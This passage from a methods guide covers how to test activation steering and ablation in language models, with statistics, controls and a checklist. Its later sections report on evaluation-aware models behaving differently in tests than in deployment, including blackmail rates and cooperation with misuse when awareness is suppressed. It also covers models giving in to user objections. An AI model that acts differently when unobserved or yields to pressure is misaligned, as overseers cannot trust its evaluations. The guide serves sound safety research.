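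If the edit changes the style of the responses, the judge may make more errors in one arm than in the other, which can create the appearance of an effect where none exists. The judge should therefore not know which arm a response came from, and a person should check samples from both.

Ablation can't reveal much about a behaviour the model rarely shows, because the rate has little room to fall. Jalal-Kamali chose a behaviour that occurred on 42% of prompts, so the rate had room to rise or fall. Adding the direction at the greatest strength tested raised the rate on the test prompts from 40% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

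### Splitting the data and counting it correctly

A researcher uses data to fit the eraser, choose the layer and measure the effect. Choosing the layer and measuring the effect on the same data exaggerates the result. Suppose ablation has no effect at any of 30 layers, and each measurement has an independent error of about 2 points. The largest of the 30 apparent effects will then typically be about 4 points, close to the size of the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring the effect at the chosen layer again on new data removes this bias.

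The data should be split by question, not by response. If the same question appears in both parts with different objections, a direction that only identifies the question can still succeed on the test data. The wording of the objections should also vary. In an earlier study with one sentence per objection, Aamir and Bin Adil found an odds ratio of 4.0 between emotional objections and plain doubt in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. With five wordings, the odds ratio was 0.86 and no longer significant.

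Responses to the same question also resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of responses to different questions. With $m$ questions, $k$ responses to each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between responses to the same question, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With 150 questions, four objections each, and a correlation of 0.5 between responses to the same question, the 600 responses provide only as much information as 240 independent ones. A confidence interval that treated all 600 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.6. To avoid this, Aamir and Bin Adil used a bootstrap that resamples whole questions.

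1. Draw as many questions as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement.
2. Keep all the responses to each question drawn, from both arms.
3. Calculate the difference in flip rate between the arms.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The ablation also affected the model's first answers, so the comparison included only questions that the model got right in both arms. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes any question that the model got wrong because of the edit. A report should state how many questions were excluded for this reason, since a large number would suggest general damage.

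The number of prompts limits what an experiment can detect. Jalal-Kamali calculated that if one condition shows a behaviour on 30% of prompts and the other never does, a paired test at a strict significance level of 0.001 would detect the difference 1.7% of the time with 20 prompts and 92% of the time with 50.

### Searching many layers or heads

Testing 30 layers at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive with probability $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or about 79%, if the tests were independent. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the true probability is lower but hard to calculate. A permutation test of the maximum statistic across layers accounts for the correlation automatically.

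1. Shuffle the labels within each question.
2. Fit and score a direction at every layer or head, and record only the highest score.
3. Repeat many times with new shuffles.
4. Count a real score as significant only if it exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima.

Aamir and Bin Adil applied this test to up to 1,920 attention heads per model, with 200 shuffles. For their main search over about 30 layers, they instead used 20 shuffles and a threshold of two standard deviations above the mean. Twenty shuffles give only a rough estimate of that threshold, and by direct counting they can't give a p-value below $1/21$, or about 0.048. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.778 against a threshold of 0.574, which is a wide margin.

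Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove a confound. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57.1% of the heads in the first layer scored above their shuffled-label thresholds, though heads that early can't encode whether the model is about to give in to an objection. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute this to their design, in which two episodes on the same question always contain different kinds of objection. A direction can therefore score above chance by picking up the wording of the objection. When they fitted a separate direction for each kind of objection, all the directions within a model pointed at least partly the same way, which suggests that wording isn't the whole explanation.

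Probing the first layer is an easy way to check for this problem. If a probe already does well there, it may be detecting information in the prompt rather than something the model has computed. Jalal-Kamali's probe on the small Llama model served the same purpose.

### Controls for the whole experiment

A positive control for the ablation uses the same hooks, engine and judge to remove something whose removal has a known effect. Aamir and Bin Adil took their ablation method from earlier work in which removing one direction stopped models from refusing requests. Repeating that test in Llama-3.1-8B would have helped to show whether their near-zero result came from the model or from the faulty text generation.

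A researcher can also train a model so that the correct result is known in advance. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints (optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to Python code during evaluations but not in deployment, then added a steering vector to make it act as if deployed. The researchers knew how the model behaved in each setting, so they could tell whether the vector worked.

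As a negative control, the researcher can shuffle the labels, repeat the entire procedure, and ablate the resulting direction. This direction is the difference between the means of two random groups, so it tends to lie along directions in which activations vary a lot. That often makes it a tougher comparison than a randomly drawn direction, along which activations usually vary little.

Developers now use related edits in safety evaluations, where weak controls could lead to false conclusions about a model's safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being evaluated. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, this steering made the model mention evaluations less often and sometimes increased misaligned responses. For Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), Anthropic found modest increases in cooperation with misuse and harmful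 system prompts, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse in real use than in tests, its recognition of tests may be part of how it recognises misuse, or the steering may have disrupted it more generally. A replication on GLM-5, an open-weight model, found that control vectors unrelated to evaluation changed the rate of blackmail in a test scenario as much as the intended vectors did, according to a summary by gentic.news. If so, the change in that test can't be attributed to evaluation awareness.

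### An ordered checklist

The checks below start with those that take little compute and those that later checks depend on. A run means one pass through the whole test set. Checks 5 to 8 matter most if the output changes a lot, and checks 4 and 9 to 11 matter most if it hardly changes.

| | Check | Condition it tests | Cost | What to conclude if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Identity hook, firing count and a reading at the next layer | The hook edited the intended tensor | A few passes | The code is wrong, and no result from it counts |
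| 2 | Two clean runs with the same engine, precision and batch size | The arms differ only in the edit | One extra run | Effects no larger than the gap between the clean runs are noise |
| 3 | Preset pass mark, shuffled labels and a positive control for the fit | The method found a real direction | Many refits, but no new text | If the positive control passed, the method found no usable direction; otherwise the fitting code needs repair |
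| 4 | Refitted probe on new text | The edit removed the concept | One set of edited activations | The result concerns the erased directions, not the concept |
| 5 | Several matched random controls | The edit removed little else | One run per control | General damage may explain the change |
| 6 | Erasure of a correlated control concept | The edit removed little else | A second set of labels and one run | The other concept may explain the change |
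| 7 | A second replacement value | The effect doesn't depend on the number written | One run, plus its random controls | The claim holds only for the value used |
| 8 | Clamping of later neurons | Later layers ran as they do on natural text | Recorded ranges and two clamped runs | Activity outside the natural range probably caused part of the change |
| 9 | Refitted probes at later layers | Later layers did not restore the concept | One probe per layer | A near-zero change is not evidence that the model ignores the concept |
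| 10 | Freezing of later components | Later layers did not mask the loss | Saved clean outputs and one run per group | The total effect may understate what the model lost |
| 11 | Positive control for the ablation | The whole experiment can detect a real effect | A second, smaller experiment | A near-zero change is uninformative |
| 12 | New questions, new wordings and a second model | The result holds beyond the original sample | About as much as the first experiment | The claim covers only the model and texts tested |
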